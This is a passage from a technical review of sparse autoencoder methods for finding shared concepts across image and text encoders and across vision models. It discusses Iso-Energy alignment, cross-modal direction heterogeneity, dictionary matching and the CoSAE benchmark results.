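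The aligned SAE actually uses a stricter criterion. Its loss rewards the average cosine similarity between the codes of matching images and captions:

$$L = L_{SAE} - \beta\, \frac{1}{b}\sum_{n=1}^{b} \cos\big(z_n^{image}, z_n^{text}\big)$$

Here $b$ is the number of pairs in a batch, and $\beta$ is about 0.0001. The loss directly rewards concept consistency, because identical codes would agree pair by pair as well as have equal energy. Good results with this loss therefore do not show that equal energy alone would have been enough.

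The weight has to be small because nothing in the loss penalises similarity between codes that do not match. Weights below 0.0001 had almost no effect, and with weights above 0.001 the SAE always learned latents that were active on every input. If an image code and a text code each have length 1 and share no latents, adding one latent at strength 3 to both raises their cosine similarity from 0 to 9/10, even though that latent carries no information about either input. Dhimoïla and colleagues chose the largest weight that lowered the explained variance by less than 0.05, and saw no such latents at that setting.

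### A test with known concepts

To check whether the loss creates false shared latents, Dhimoïla and colleagues generated artificial image and text vectors whose similarities resembled those in CLIP. In one version, each shared concept had nearly the same direction in images and texts, so Iso-Energy held. In the other, the two directions clearly differed, so the correct dictionary had a separate latent for each modality.

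They compared each learned dictionary with the true one. To compute matching accuracy, they paired every learned latent with a true concept and averaged the similarity between each pair's activations, so higher is better. They also measured the distance between the learned and true directions, where lower is better.

| Directions in images and texts | Measure | Unaligned SAE | Aligned SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
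| Different (Iso-Energy fails) | Matching accuracy | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Different (Iso-Energy fails) | Distance | 0.197 | 0.185 |
| Same (Iso-Energy holds) | Matching accuracy | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| Same (Iso-Energy holds) | Distance | 0.396 | 0.184 |

When the directions differed, both SAEs recovered the dictionary about equally well, so the loss did not merge the directions. When they were the same, the unaligned SAE learned false single-modality latents and the aligned SAE did much better. All four dictionaries had an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. This is strong evidence that a modality split can appear even when the concepts are shared, and that reconstruction quality does not reveal it.

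The test is less convincing as proof that the alignment loss is safe, because it used only one degree of difference between the directions, and alignment losses can provably merge distinct directions under other conditions. With an accuracy of 0.52, the aligned SAE's activations also still differed considerably from the true ones, even though its directions were about as accurate as the other version's.

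### What the aligned SAE changes in real encoders

On the six real encoders, the aligned SAE explained nearly as much variance as the unaligned one. The largest drop was from 0.859 to 0.837, for the smaller CLIP model. But alignment changed which latents linked the modalities. Dhimoïla and colleagues classify a latent as bimodal if images account for between 5% and 95% of its energy, and as unimodal otherwise. They then divide the total bridge score of pairs with at least one bimodal latent by the total for pairs with none. This ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.23 for the smaller CLIP model. They report an increase of more than tenfold across models, but their figures show one that large only for the smaller CLIP model. For the other five, the ratio rose by a factor of 1.6 to 3.9.

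Part of the improvement comes from fixing a weakness of the original SAE, which uses matching pursuit. This method picks the latent that best fits a vector, subtracts its contribution and repeats with the remainder. An ordinary TopK SAE on the same CLIP model already had a ratio of 1.98 without any alignment loss. Deleting the TopK SAE's unimodal latents lowered recall, the share of searches that return the right partner first, by 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the matching pursuit SAE with the alignment loss and 22 without it. The TopK SAE explained less variance (0.78), however, so it isn't better on every measure.

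The deletion is an experiment on the modality gap. Dhimoïla and colleagues set all unimodal latents to zero and rebuilt the vectors from the bimodal ones. On LAION, the collection of web images and captions they had used for training, the distance between the average image and text vectors fell from 0.72 to 0.04 for the smaller CLIP model, and from 0.97 to 0.03 for SigLIP. They conclude that unimodal latents fully explain the gap and that removing them does not harm performance. Recall before and after the deletion gives a more mixed picture:

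| Encoder | LAION, all latents | LAION, bimodal only | COCO, all latents | COCO, bimodal only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller | 88.2% | 76.0% | 53.4% | 43.0% |
| CLIP, larger | 90.9% | 89.1% | 56.6% | 53.6% |
| OpenCLIP, smaller | 95.2% | 93.3% | 61.7% | 57.5% |
| OpenCLIP, larger | 96.4% | 96.4% | 67.8% | 63.3% |
| SigLIP | 90.7% | 90.1% | 63.6% | 58.1% |
| SigLIP2 | 30.7% | 31.3% | 63.6% | 60.0% |

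On LAION, the claim holds approximately for every encoder except the smaller CLIP model. On COCO, every encoder lost between 3 and 10 percentage points. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet changed by between −1 and +2 points. All of these comparisons start from vectors that the SAE had already reconstructed, and the reconstruction itself often caused the larger loss. With its original vectors, the smaller CLIP model's recall on COCO was 71%.

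A simpler way to reduce the gap is to subtract the average image vector from all images and the average text vector from all texts. This slightly improved recall on LAION but left the image and text distributions almost as far apart as before. Deleting the unimodal latents brought them much closer together, so the gap is more than a constant offset.

A large part of it does behave like one, however. The strongest unimodal latents for texts had nearly identical directions and were never active together, but almost every caption activated exactly one of them. They are variations of a single "this is text" direction. Weaker unimodal latents represented things expected in only one modality, such as badly cropped pictures or lists of names.

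Dhimoïla and colleagues also used the bimodal latents to edit searches. On a fashion dataset, they added the vector of a text such as "is not red but blue" to the vector of a source image and searched for the picture described. Adding only the text's bimodal latents improved recall slightly, from 79.4% to 81.2% for SigLIP and by less for the other encoders. It also made the edited vectors much harder to distinguish from real image vectors. For SigLIP2, a classifier could tell them apart with 99% accuracy after ordinary addition and 61% when only the bimodal latents were added (chance is 50%). The bimodal latents therefore carry content that transfers from text to images.

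Papadimitriou and colleagues found instead that pairs of single-modality latents link images and texts. Both findings can be right because they describe different dictionaries of the same kind of embedding. CLIP's vectors contain the common information either way, and the SAE's training largely determines whether one latent or two represent it. There is therefore little reason to conclude from a modality split that CLIP lacks a common concept, or from a shared latent that it stores the concept as a single direction.

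### Requiring agreement elsewhere

Two other methods don't require an image and its caption to have the same sparse code. *SCoCCA* (Gordon, Levi and Gilboa, 2026) aligns the CLIP vectors before looking for sparse codes. It uses canonical correlation analysis, which finds a direction in the image vectors and a direction in the text vectors along which matching images and texts are as strongly correlated as possible. The analysis then finds further pairs of directions uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The two directions in a pair can differ, so a concept can have its own direction in each modality.

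The dictionary, however, contains only directions for images. Gordon and colleagues name each one after the ImageNet class whose average image vector fits it best, then compute sparse codes for new images. Captions influence which directions the method finds, but it doesn't compute sparse codes for them, so it can't show whether an image and its caption activate the same latents. Gordon and colleagues also report their results on images, and claim the best so far in reconstruction and in editing concepts, such as removing one or swapping "cube" for "cylinder".

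Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, train one SAE on the activations of both image patches and text tokens inside Qwen2.5-VL, a language model that also takes images as input. They group patches into regions using the model's attention and the distance between patches. One loss term encourages the patches in a region to activate the same few latents, and another discourages a latent from being active in several regions. Both terms apply only to image patches, so neither requires images and text to activate the same latents.

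Liao and colleagues had language models summarise the image regions and the texts that activate each latent, then judge whether the two summaries were consistent. With a standard SAE, 66% to 77% of the interpretable latents had a summary for both modalities, but only about 30% of these had consistent summaries. The usual problem in this model is therefore that one latent represents different concepts in images and texts, rather than that one concept is split into separate image and text latents.

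The structured SAE raised the share of these multimodal latents that were consistent in all four layers tested, for example from 32.7% to 36.6% in layer 10. But far fewer interpretable latents were multimodal, 48.2% instead of 77.0% in that layer. The product of the two rates, which is the share of interpretable latents with a consistent meaning in both modalities, therefore fell from about 25% to 18%. It also fell in layers 15 and 20, and rose slightly in layer 5. The method seems to have made many latents specialise in images, leaving fewer but more consistent multimodal ones. Some latents still had unrelated meanings in the two modalities. For example, one responded to pugs in images and to the word "umpire" in text.

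## When one concept has different directions in images and texts

The group-sparse and Iso-Energy losses encourage an image and its caption to activate the same latent. A latent in an ordinary SAE has one direction, so sharing a latent for dogs works well only if the encoder represents dogs in photographs and captions along nearly the same direction. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, measured these image and text directions in dual encoders and found that they often differ. They call the mismatch cross-modal feature heterogeneity and argue that it is a key cause of the modality split.

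### The angle between image and text latents

For each of four dual encoders (CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP2), Lee and colleagues trained one SAE on image vectors from MS COCO and another on the caption vectors. Each SAE had 8,192 latents and K = 8. Because the two SAEs were trained separately, no loss aligned their directions. The directions are still comparable because both SAEs decode into the same joint embedding space.

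To find latents for the same concept, they computed the correlation $c_{ij}$ between the activations of image latent $i$ and text latent $j$ over matching images and captions. They then measured the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the two latents' directions, which is 0 for identical directions and 1 for perpendicular ones.

Strongly correlated latents tended to have closer directions, but even at correlations of 0.8 or more, the distances were centred on a value above zero. An image latent and a text latent that both responded to baseball had a correlation of 0.67 and a distance of 0.42, an angle of about 55 degrees. A pair for policemen had a distance of 0.50, or 60 degrees. Larger versions of the four encoders showed the same pattern.

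Some of this distance may come from the SAEs rather than the encoders, since latents vary between training runs. Papadimitriou and colleagues found that the most important latents vary little and the rest vary a lot. This variation probably can't explain a similarity of 0.58 for a common concept like baseball, but it could explain one that low for a rare concept. Training two image SAEs with different seeds and pairing their latents by correlation would show how much distance to expect when the concepts are certainly the same.

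The small K may also contribute, because with only eight active latents, each one has to represent much of the input. The image latent for baseball may therefore include the field and the uniforms, which captions often leave out. The image and text latents would then differ partly in meaning, despite their high correlation.

Lee and colleagues also prove that a modality gap implies heterogeneity. They assume that an image and its caption contain the same concepts at the same strengths. If every concept also had the same direction in both modalities, the two vectors would be identical, so any difference between matching vectors must come from at least one concept with two directions. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption, but real captions omit things, and an encoder may add a component that only marks the modality. For example, the dog photograph (0.8, 0.6) and its caption (0.8,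 −0.6) from the previous section could be two dog directions with a cosine of 0.28, or one dog direction, (1, 0), plus a modality component, and we can't determine which from the vectors alone.

Lee and colleagues suggest that heterogeneity may arise because dual-encoder training puts more pressure on frequently active concepts. Rarer concepts would then remain less aligned. One could test this by comparing the distance between image and text directions for common and rare concepts.

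### What reconstruction alone favours

Their theory describes an image vector $x$ and its caption's vector $y$ with one set of strengths $z_i$ and two sets of directions:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, \phi_i, \qquad y = \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\, \psi_i$$

Concept $i$ has the unit-length directions $\phi_i$ in images and $\psi_i$ in texts. The theory uses a simplified SAE that encodes and decodes with the same weights, has no offset and keeps only the highest-scoring latent (Top-1). Lee and colleagues also consider the limit in which concepts are so rare that an input hardly ever contains more than one. The SAE then only has to store $2n$ directions so that it can reproduce each one separately.

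If the SAE has at least $2n$ latents, the best solution is to give each direction its own latent. Dogs in photographs and dogs in captions then activate different latents, and the reconstruction error is practically zero. With fewer latents, some directions have to share a latent. For two equally strong directions with cosine $\rho$, the best shared direction lies halfway between them and adds $1 - \rho$ to the total squared error. The SAE therefore merges directions that are close in angle, regardless of whether they represent the same concept.

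Suppose the image and text directions for "dog" have a cosine of 0.5, while the image directions for "dog" and "wolf" have a cosine of 0.8. If the SAE has one latent too few to give each direction its own, it will merge the two image directions, because they are closer, and leave the image and text directions for "dog" separate. A smaller dictionary therefore makes shared latents more common but doesn't reliably produce them.

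The restriction to one active latent matters because with K = 2, a second latent could represent the modality component and leave the dog latent shared. The theory shows why a split can be optimal, but not that an SAE with 20 or 32 active latents has to produce one.

Lee and colleagues tested the theory on synthetic vectors with 1,024 shared concepts, another 512 that occurred only in images and another 512 that occurred only in texts. They compared a shared SAE with 8,192 latents to two separate SAEs with 4,096 each. When the image and text directions of a concept were identical, the shared SAE had lower errors. When the directions were close but not identical, the shared SAE often merged them, and the separate SAEs recovered the true directions better.

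This supports the practical point but doesn't quite fit the theory. The data contained 3,072 directions, and the shared SAE had more than enough latents to give each its own. Lee and colleagues note that some of an SAE's latents can be dead, meaning they never activate, which leaves fewer usable ones. Training may also have settled on a solution that merged directions even though a better one existed.

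### What an alignment loss does to two directions

Lee and colleagues study the two alignment losses by reducing the problem further, to a single concept. Their version of the Iso-Energy loss takes the reconstruction errors and subtracts $\lambda$ times the inner product of the image and text codes.

Suppose the concept has strength 1 and its two directions have a cosine of 0.5. With two separate latents, the SAE makes no error, but the codes have no latent in common, so the inner product is zero and the total loss is 0. With one latent, the best direction is the normalised average of the two:

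$$w = \frac{\phi + \psi}{\|\phi + \psi\|}, \qquad w \cdot \phi = w \cdot \psi = \sqrt{\frac{1 + \rho}{2}} = \sqrt{0.75} \approx 0.87$$

The latent activates at 0.87 on both the image and the text. Its contribution has a squared length of 0.75, so each reconstruction loses a quarter of the concept's energy. The two errors add up to 0.5, and the inner product of the codes is 0.87 × 0.87 = 0.75. The total loss is 0.5 − 0.75λ, which falls below 0 once λ exceeds 0.67. In general, the critical weight is

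$$\lambda^\star = \frac{2(1 - \rho)}{1 + \rho}$$

Below this weight, the two directions stay exactly as they were. Above it, the average replaces both:

| Cosine between image and text directions | Critical weight | Cosine with the merged direction | Energy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 5% |
| 0.58 (the baseball pair) | 0.53 | 0.89 | 21% |
| 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.87 | 25% |
| 0.28 (the toy dog vectors) | 1.13 | 0.80 | 36% |

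The calculation uses only the angle between the two directions and the fact that they always occur together, so it would give the same result for two different concepts, such as dogs and leashes, if they always occurred together. A shared latent produced this way may also have a direction that neither modality uses.

Above a critical weight, the group-sparse loss also replaces the two directions with their average. This weight is about 0.65 when the directions have a cosine of 0.5 and the concept has a strength of 1. Above a weight of about 1.22, the loss is lower when nothing activates, so the concept disappears from the code. Both thresholds are proportional to the concept's strength, so no single weight suits all concepts, at least in this simplified SAE. With a weight of 0.2, a concept of strength 1 would stay split, one of strength 0.25 would merge, and one of strength 0.1 would disappear.

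In synthetic data where matching image and text directions were a distance of 0.5 apart, raising the Iso-Energy weight made the image and text codes agree more but made the recovered directions less accurate. Raising the group-sparse weight eventually made both worse. These results agree with the theory, even though the data contained many concepts and the SAEs kept 16 latents active.

### Whether the results on the aligned SAE conflict

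Dhimoïla and colleagues reported that their aligned SAE, which uses the Iso-Energy loss, didn't create shared latents when the true image and text directions differed. This seems to contradict the theory, but they gave the loss a weight of only about 0.0001.

That number isn't directly comparable with 0.67, because the aligned SAE rewards the cosine similarity of the codes instead of their inner product. If both codes contain only the same latent, their cosine is 1, however strongly it activates. In the example above, merging would then add 0.5 to the reconstruction error and give a reward of λ, so the critical weight would be 0.5. This is still 5,000 times the weight that Dhimoïla and colleagues used.

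The difference shrinks if the training program averages the squared error over the 512 entries of a CLIP vector instead of summing it. The critical weight would then be 0.5 / 512, or about 0.001, which is ten times the weight used. The reported errors suggest that the program does average. For the smaller CLIP model, alignment raised the summed squared error from 0.141 to 0.163. A cosine term with a weight of 0.0001 can reduce the loss by at most 0.0002, which is far less than this increase of 0.022. Averaged over 512 entries, however, the increase is only about 0.00004, which the cosine term can offset.

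On this scale, a weight of 0.0001 would merge two directions only if their cosine were above about 0.95. In the synthetic test, Dhimoïla and colleagues set the cosine of the differing directions 0.1 above the average similarity of matching vectors. They chose the data to resemble CLIP's. Since CLIP's average image and text vectors are 0.72 apart, the average similarity of matching vectors can't exceed 1 − 0.72²/2 ≈ 0.74. The directions therefore had a cosine of at most about 0.84, which is below that threshold, so the theory also predicts that they would stay separate.

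The two results are therefore compatible. The aligned SAE kept the directions separate because its loss had too little weight to merge them, not because the loss distinguishes directions that should stay separate from those that should merge. Dhimoïla and colleagues list sensitivity to this weight as a limitation.

In the one-concept theory, such a weak loss cannot affect directions 60 degrees apart, yet it changed the dictionaries of real encoders a lot. A likely reason is that their SAEs had 20 active latents, so they could represent a photograph with a shared dog latent plus some image latents almost as accurately as with a separate dog latent for images. A weak loss would then be enough to decide between the two. If this explanation is right, many of the concepts that an ordinary SAE splits can be described by one shared direction plus a correction for the modality, and the angles that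 Lee and colleagues measured depend partly on how their SAEs divided the vectors into latents.

### Matching separate dictionaries

To avoid the compromise, Lee and colleagues propose training separate SAEs for images and texts and pairing the latents afterwards. They take the correlations $c_{ij}$ over the training pairs and use the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. They then renumber the text latents so that each has the same number as its partner. Renumbering doesn't change the directions or activations, so the reconstructions stay the same.

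The resulting dictionary is shared in that each concept has one number, but separate directions for images and texts. It resembles a USAE in this way, except that no loss links the two encoders while the SAEs are trained. As with the bridge score, agreement between the latents therefore mostly reflects the embeddings, which CLIP's training had already aligned.

They compared the methods on CLIP, using about 2.8 million captioned images from the CC3M dataset and K = 32. The two separate SAEs together had as many parameters as one shared SAE. For the search tests, they ranked the sparse codes of MS COCO images and captions by cosine similarity and counted how often the right partner came first (Recall@1):

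| Method | Reconstruction error on COCO | Image finds its caption | Caption finds its image | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared SAE | 0.090 | 6.1% | 3.4% | 15.7% |
| Shared SAE, Iso-Energy loss | 0.091 | 4.7% | 2.7% | 13.0% |
| Shared SAE, group-sparse loss | 0.105 | 7.1% | 4.3% | 26.6% |
| Separate SAEs, unmatched | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Separate SAEs, matched | 0.089 | 16.0% | 11.4% | 25.1% |

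Without matching, the separate SAEs performed at chance level, as expected when the numbering is arbitrary. Renumbering alone raised Recall@1 to 16.0%, more than twice the best result of a shared SAE. The matching used CC3M and the search test used MS COCO, so the improvement isn't just due to chance correlations in the training pairs. But even the best codes found the right caption for only about one image in six.

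The Iso-Energy result is probably weak evidence about that loss. Its Recall@1 varied by 1.9 points across three runs, so it isn't clearly worse than the plain shared SAE. The reconstruction errors are also almost identical, as one would expect if the loss's weight was too small to affect the dictionary. The original aligned SAE used matching pursuit instead of TopK, so the method tested here isn't quite the same.

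The group-sparse baseline may be weaker than the method it represents. Kaushik and colleagues also used cross-modal masking, which slightly improved their ImageNet accuracy, while Lee and colleagues describe only the loss. The group-sparse SAE's higher reconstruction error fits the prediction that merging directions loses energy. But the loss also penalises large activations, so some of the error may come from weaker activations.

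### How far the advantage extends

The results depend on the encoder and on K. The next table compares the matched SAEs with the best of the three shared SAEs in each setting:

| Encoder and K | Image finds caption: matched | Image finds caption: best shared | ImageNet: matched | ImageNet: best shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, smaller, K = 16 | 13.3% | 5.1% | 22.9% | 20.3% |
| CLIP, smaller, K = 32 | 16.0% | 7.1% | 25.1% | 26.6% |
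| CLIP, smaller, K = 64 | 11.2% | 11.8% | 19.3% | 33.0% |
| CLIP, larger, K = 32 | 22.6% | 18.2% | 35.9% | 45.0% |
| OpenCLIP, smaller, K = 32 | 21.0% | 10.1% | 29.2% | 34.3% |
| OpenCLIP, larger, K = 32 | 27.4% | 27.1% | 42.4% | 53.9% |

When retrieving captions for images, matching was clearly better in four of the six settings and practically tied in the other two. When retrieving images for captions, it had the highest average in all six. On ImageNet, the group-sparse loss did better than matching everywhere except at K = 16, often by a wide margin. With the larger encoders, even the plain shared SAE was more accurate than the matched ones (38.9% against 35.9% for CLIP, and 50.9% against 42.4% for OpenCLIP).

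The plain shared SAE on the larger OpenCLIP model, trained without an alignment loss, also found the right caption for 26.5% of images. The Top-1 theory predicts that, in a large enough dictionary, reconstruction splits every concept into two latents, one for images and one for texts. If that had happened here, the image and text codes would have had nothing in common. Real SAEs evidently use many of the same latents for images and texts without being trained to.

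The weaker ImageNet results might come from rare concepts. A shared SAE applies the same encoder to images and texts, so a latent that learns a rare dog breed from one modality can also activate on the other, because CLIP aligns the two. Matching estimates the correlation between an image latent and a text latent from pairs in which both are active, and CC3M may contain few captions that name the breed.

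A steering experiment gives more direct evidence about individual pairs of latents than search or classification does. For each of the 80 object categories in MS COCO, Lee and colleagues found the text latent whose activation differed most between captions that mentioned the object and captions that didn't. They took the direction of the image latent with the same number and added it to the vectors of 100 images without the object. They searched for the real images nearest to the resulting vectors and checked whether those images contained the object. They did so more often with the matched SAEs than with the shared ones.

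A wrong partner would have steered towards the wrong object, so many of the pairs for these common objects must be at least roughly right. The comparison with the shared SAEs is less fair, because if a shared SAE has split the concept, the chosen latent is for captions, and its direction points partly towards the text vectors instead of images of the object.

### Latents without a counterpart

Matching separate dictionaries requires paired data, as the alignment losses do. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that correlations may be less accurate when the pairs are noisy or loosely related. The angle between the directions could help exclude concepts that merely occur together, as it does in the bridge score. But this check is less decisive when one concept can have different directions in images and texts, because a large angle no longer rules out a common meaning.

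Another problem is that the Hungarian algorithm pairs as many latents as possible. Lee and colleagues exclude dead latents but set no minimum correlation for the rest. An image latent for badly cropped pictures could therefore get the same number as a text latent for lists of names, simply because both were left over.

The one-to-one rule can also separate latents that belong together. Suppose the image SAE has one latent for small dogs and one for large dogs, while the text SAE has a single dog latent and a latent for lists of names. The dog latent has a correlation of 0.5 with the small-dog latent and 0.45 with the large-dog latent, and the names latent has no correlation with either. Pairing the small-dog latent with the dog latent gives the highest total correlation, but it leaves the large-dog latent paired with the names latent. A photograph of a large dog and its caption would then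 activate latents with different numbers, although both SAEs represent dogs. Such cases are probably common, given the many-to-many links that Papadimitriou and colleagues found.

Lee and colleagues included 1,024 concepts that occurred in only one modality in their synthetic data, but they did not measure which latents the algorithm paired with the latents for these concepts. On real encoders, the number of matched latents does not indicate how many concepts images and texts share, because the algorithm would match nearly all live latents even if the two modalities shared no concepts. The correlation of each pair is more informative. Leaving pairs below a chosen correlation unmatched would allow the dictionary to contain latents exclusive to one modality, but the number of shared latents would then depend on the threshold.

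## Measuring translation and concept consistency separately

Label overlap, firing entropy and recall measure sharing in different ways, but none clearly separates translation from concept consistency. Dhimoila and colleagues give each property its own training loss and score. They apply the scores to a crosscoder, a USAE and their own method, the Coupled Sparse Autoencoder (CoSAE).

### Four properties and their losses

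Let $E_i$ and $D_i$ be the encoder and decoder for model $i$, and let $x_i$ and $x_j$ be the activations of two models on the same input. Translation requires $D_j(E_i(x_i)) = x_j$, and concept consistency requires $E_i(x_i) = E_j(x_j)$. Each property also has a distributional version, which compares whole collections of vectors and therefore needs no paired data:

| | Pair by pair | In distribution |
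|---|---|---|
| Translation | A's code for an image rebuilds B's activations for that image | The rebuilt activations, taken together, are distributed like B's real ones |
| Concept consistency | An image has the same code in A and B | A's codes, taken together, are distributed like B's |

For paired data, the two losses are the average squared errors:

$$L_{tr} = \mathbb{E}\,\|D_j(E_i(x_i)) - x_j\|^2, \qquad L_{cont} = \mathbb{E}\,\|E_i(x_i) - E_j(x_j)\|^2$$

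The distributional losses rely on a theorem that two distributions are equal if their projections onto every line are equal. For translation, each training step picks random lines and compares the projections of the rebuilt and real activations. For codes, it compares how each active latent activates in A with how the same latent activates in B.

If the codes match pair by pair, their distributions must match too, but codes can have matching distributions without matching pair by pair. Suppose dogs appear in 10% of photographs and cars in a different 10%. If latent 1 responds to dogs in A and to cars in B, always at strength 1, it is active on 10% of photographs in both models. The distributional loss for this latent is zero, although the two models never activate it on the same photograph.

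### When one property implies the other

If each SAE reconstructs its own model's activations perfectly, concept consistency implies translation. When the two codes are equal, $D_j(E_i(x_i)) = D_j(E_j(x_j)) = x_j$.

In the other direction, translation gives $D_j(E_i(x_i)) = x_j = D_j(E_j(x_j))$, so the two codes decode to the same vector. The codes themselves are guaranteed to be equal only if the decoder is injective, meaning it never maps two different codes to the same vector. Dhimoila and colleagues credit this condition to Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen, whose *Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (2023) studied a network with one shared representation for images and text.

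A dictionary with 6,144 directions in 768 dimensions can't be injective on all codes, but it only has to be injective on the codes that the encoders produce. If each of these codes has at most 38 active latents, the condition holds as long as every set of 76 directions is linearly independent. Random directions in 768 dimensions would practically always satisfy this. The size of the dictionary therefore doesn't break the condition by itself, but two copies of the same direction do, because they are linearly dependent.

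Translation training can create such copies. In the earlier example, A encoded dogs with latent 1 and B with latent 4, and each decoder stored its dog direction at both latents. A crosscoder's shared budget discourages this, because using both latents takes up two places in it. In SAEs trained for translation, each encoder has its own budget and uses only one of the copies, so the split takes up no extra place in either budget.

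Dhimoila and colleagues prove that in the linear case without sparsity, once the scale of the codes is fixed, training for translation and training for consistency lead to the same encoders, those of canonical correlation analysis.

### How InterVenchA scores the two properties

Dhimoila and colleagues built the benchmark InterVenchA for this purpose. It adapts tests from SAEBench, a benchmark for SAEs on language models. Each test measures something in one model and then checks whether it transfers to another.

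The central test is a sparse probe, a classifier for ImageNet classes that uses only a few latents. The benchmark trains one version on A's sparse codes and applies the same weights to B's codes. The other version works on activations. It uses one weight per latent to combine A's decoder directions into a single direction that detects the class in A's activations. To transfer this probe to B, the benchmark uses the same weights to combine B's decoder directions.

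The split dog concept shows why both versions are necessary. Suppose a probe trained on A detects dogs from latent 1 alone. It fails on B's codes because B uses latent 4 for dogs, but it works on B's activations because B's decoder also stores the dog direction at latent 1. The first version therefore tests concept consistency, and the second tests translation.

Two further tests delete latents. Unlearning deletes the latents that carry the attributes of celebrity faces, then checks that a classifier can no longer detect those attributes but can still recognise ImageNet classes. Targeted probe perturbation deletes the latents for ten ImageNet classes and checks that a classifier can no longer recognise them but can still recognise the other classes. The score multiplies the share of unwanted information removed by the share of other information kept, so removing 0.9 and keeping 0.8 gives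 0.72. The benchmark measures transfer by selecting the latents in one model and deleting them in another.

The consistency score averages these three tests on codes. The translation score averages the three tests on activations, the $R^2$ of the translated activations, and faithfulness, which measures how well a model still performs its task when translated activations replace its own. An extraction score averages all the tests without any transfer.

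Faithfulness is a poor measure of translation. SAEs trained with no link between the models scored zero on the other four translation tests but 0.69 on faithfulness, which raised their average to 0.137. With a translation loss, faithfulness reached 1.19, meaning the task loss was lower with translated activations than with the model's own. The benchmark also sets the two deletion scores to zero when the probe's accuracy is below about 10%, so there can be weak agreement even when the consistency score is zero.

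### What each loss achieves on three vision encoders

Dhimoila and colleagues trained SAEs on ViT, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with one activation vector per ImageNet image, 6,144 latents and an average of 38 active. They added different losses to the ordinary reconstruction loss:

| Added losses | Extraction | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.913 | 0.137 | 0.000 |
| Translation | 0.902 | 0.728 | 0.217 |
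| Code matching | 0.576 | 0.140 | 0.602 |
| Both | 0.836 | 0.733 | 0.619 |

With training for translation alone, a sparse probe was 78% accurate on a model's own codes but only 19% accurate on another model's. Both models' codes contained the class information, but mostly in different latents. Training for translation also reduced the variance that a model's code explained in its own activations from 84% to 72%. The code explained 47% of the variance in another model's activations.

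Code matching alone did not produce translation, which is more surprising because equal codes imply translation even without injectivity. However, the proof requires the codes to be exactly equal, and a probe can transfer when only a few latents agree. Suppose A and B both activate latent 1 at strength 1 for a dog, but A represents the background with latent 2 at strength 3 and B with latent 3 at strength 3. A dog probe that reads latent 1 transfers perfectly, but rebuilding B from A's code gets the background wrong. If the latents' directions are perpendicular unit vectors, the squared error is 9 + 9 = 18, which is worse than the error of 10 from predicting zero.

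The code-matching loss should discourage such a large mismatch, but it also falls if both codes shrink, and Dhimoila and colleagues note that codes of zero minimise it. The reconstruction loss prevents the codes from collapsing to zero, but longer decoder directions could compensate for weaker activations if the length of those directions isn't fixed. Zhu and Luo's loss is less vulnerable to this shrinkage because it normalises the activations on each patch before measuring how much the two sets of active latents overlap. A separate term compares the strengths of the latents active in both models.

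Dhimoila and colleagues' conclusion that code matching alone damages the extracted concepts is doubtful. They base it on a drop in the extraction score to 0.576, but in this run all three tests on a model's own codes scored exactly zero, while the same probes scored 0.46 when transferred to another model's codes. A probe is very unlikely to fail on the codes it was trained on and succeed on others, so the zeros seem to reflect a faulty or missing measurement. Code matching also left extraction almost unchanged on CLIP and improved it on language models.

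The asymmetry was clearer on artificial data with 3,072 known concepts. Code matching scored 0.98 on translation and 0.99 on consistency, while translation training scored 0.99 on translation but 0.00 on consistency. Translation training can still align the latents, as it did in the paper's other artificial test, where each model also had private factors.

### Why a round trip doesn't show alignment

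Earlier work on unpaired data often used cycle consistency instead of translation. Cycle consistency requires that converting A's activations to B's and back recovers the original. This can succeed even if every concept is wrong after the conversion to B. Suppose latent 1 stands for dogs in A and cars in B. A's encoder activates latent 1 for a dog, B's decoder turns it into a car, B's encoder turns the car back into latent 1, and A's decoder returns the original dog.

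The measurements agree with the example. The round trip had an $R^2$ of 0.56 with no link between the models, but only 0.12 with the translation loss, which greatly improved alignment. A cycle-consistency loss left the translation score at 0.072 and the consistency score at zero. It also lowered the round-trip $R^2$ to 0.39 when it was supposed to raise that value, so this training may not have worked properly.

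*Semi-supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* found that cycle consistency was critical for learning from few matched pairs. In principle, a few pairs can determine which concepts correspond, and training the model to recover each representation after translating it to the other modality and back can then help with the rest. But in experiments by Dhimoila and colleagues, adding the cycle loss always seemed to reduce performance, whatever other losses they used.

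### How many pairs are necessary

CoSAE combines both pairwise losses with both distributional ones. It applies the distributional losses to all the data and the pairwise losses only to matched inputs, of which there can be few. On the three vision encoders, the detailed results are:

| Matched images | Distributional losses | Translation | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | No | 0.733 | 0.619 |
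| None | Yes | 0.143 | 0.000 |
| 1 in 10 | Yes | 0.729 | 0.813 |
| 1 in 100 | Yes | 0.732 | 0.795 |
| 1 in 1,000 | Yes | 0.602 | 0.544 |

Matching the distributions without pairs achieved nothing, as the example with dogs and cars would suggest. The one unexplained exception is a translation score of 0.524 in the detailed results for the distributional translation loss alone, even though the translated activations explained none of the variance. The main results give 0.025 for the same setting, so the higher figure may be an error.

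One pair in 100, or about 12,000 images, was enough for strong alignment. Dhimoila and colleagues claim in their abstract that one in 1,000 is enough, and their main results list nearly the same scores, 0.738 and 0.795, for that proportion. But the detailed results list these scores under one in 100 and show a clear drop at one in 1,000. For vision encoders, the abstract therefore seems to understate the proportion needed by a factor of ten.

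Using 1% of the pairs gave better consistency than using all of them. The run with all the pairs had no distributional losses, so the improvement could come from those losses or from applying the code-matching loss less often. With 1% of the pairs, a sparse probe's accuracy fell only from 75% to 72% when it was moved from one model's codes to another's.

The experiment is also a best case for learning from unpaired data, because both models received the same images. Dhimoila and colleagues unpaired the inputs only by shuffling the images separately for each model. Real collections of unpaired photographs and texts differ in content, so the distributional loss would penalise a latent that correctly detects sky for being active more often in photographs than in texts. A test on separate collections would show how well the method handles this difference.

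### The crosscoder's encoders on their own

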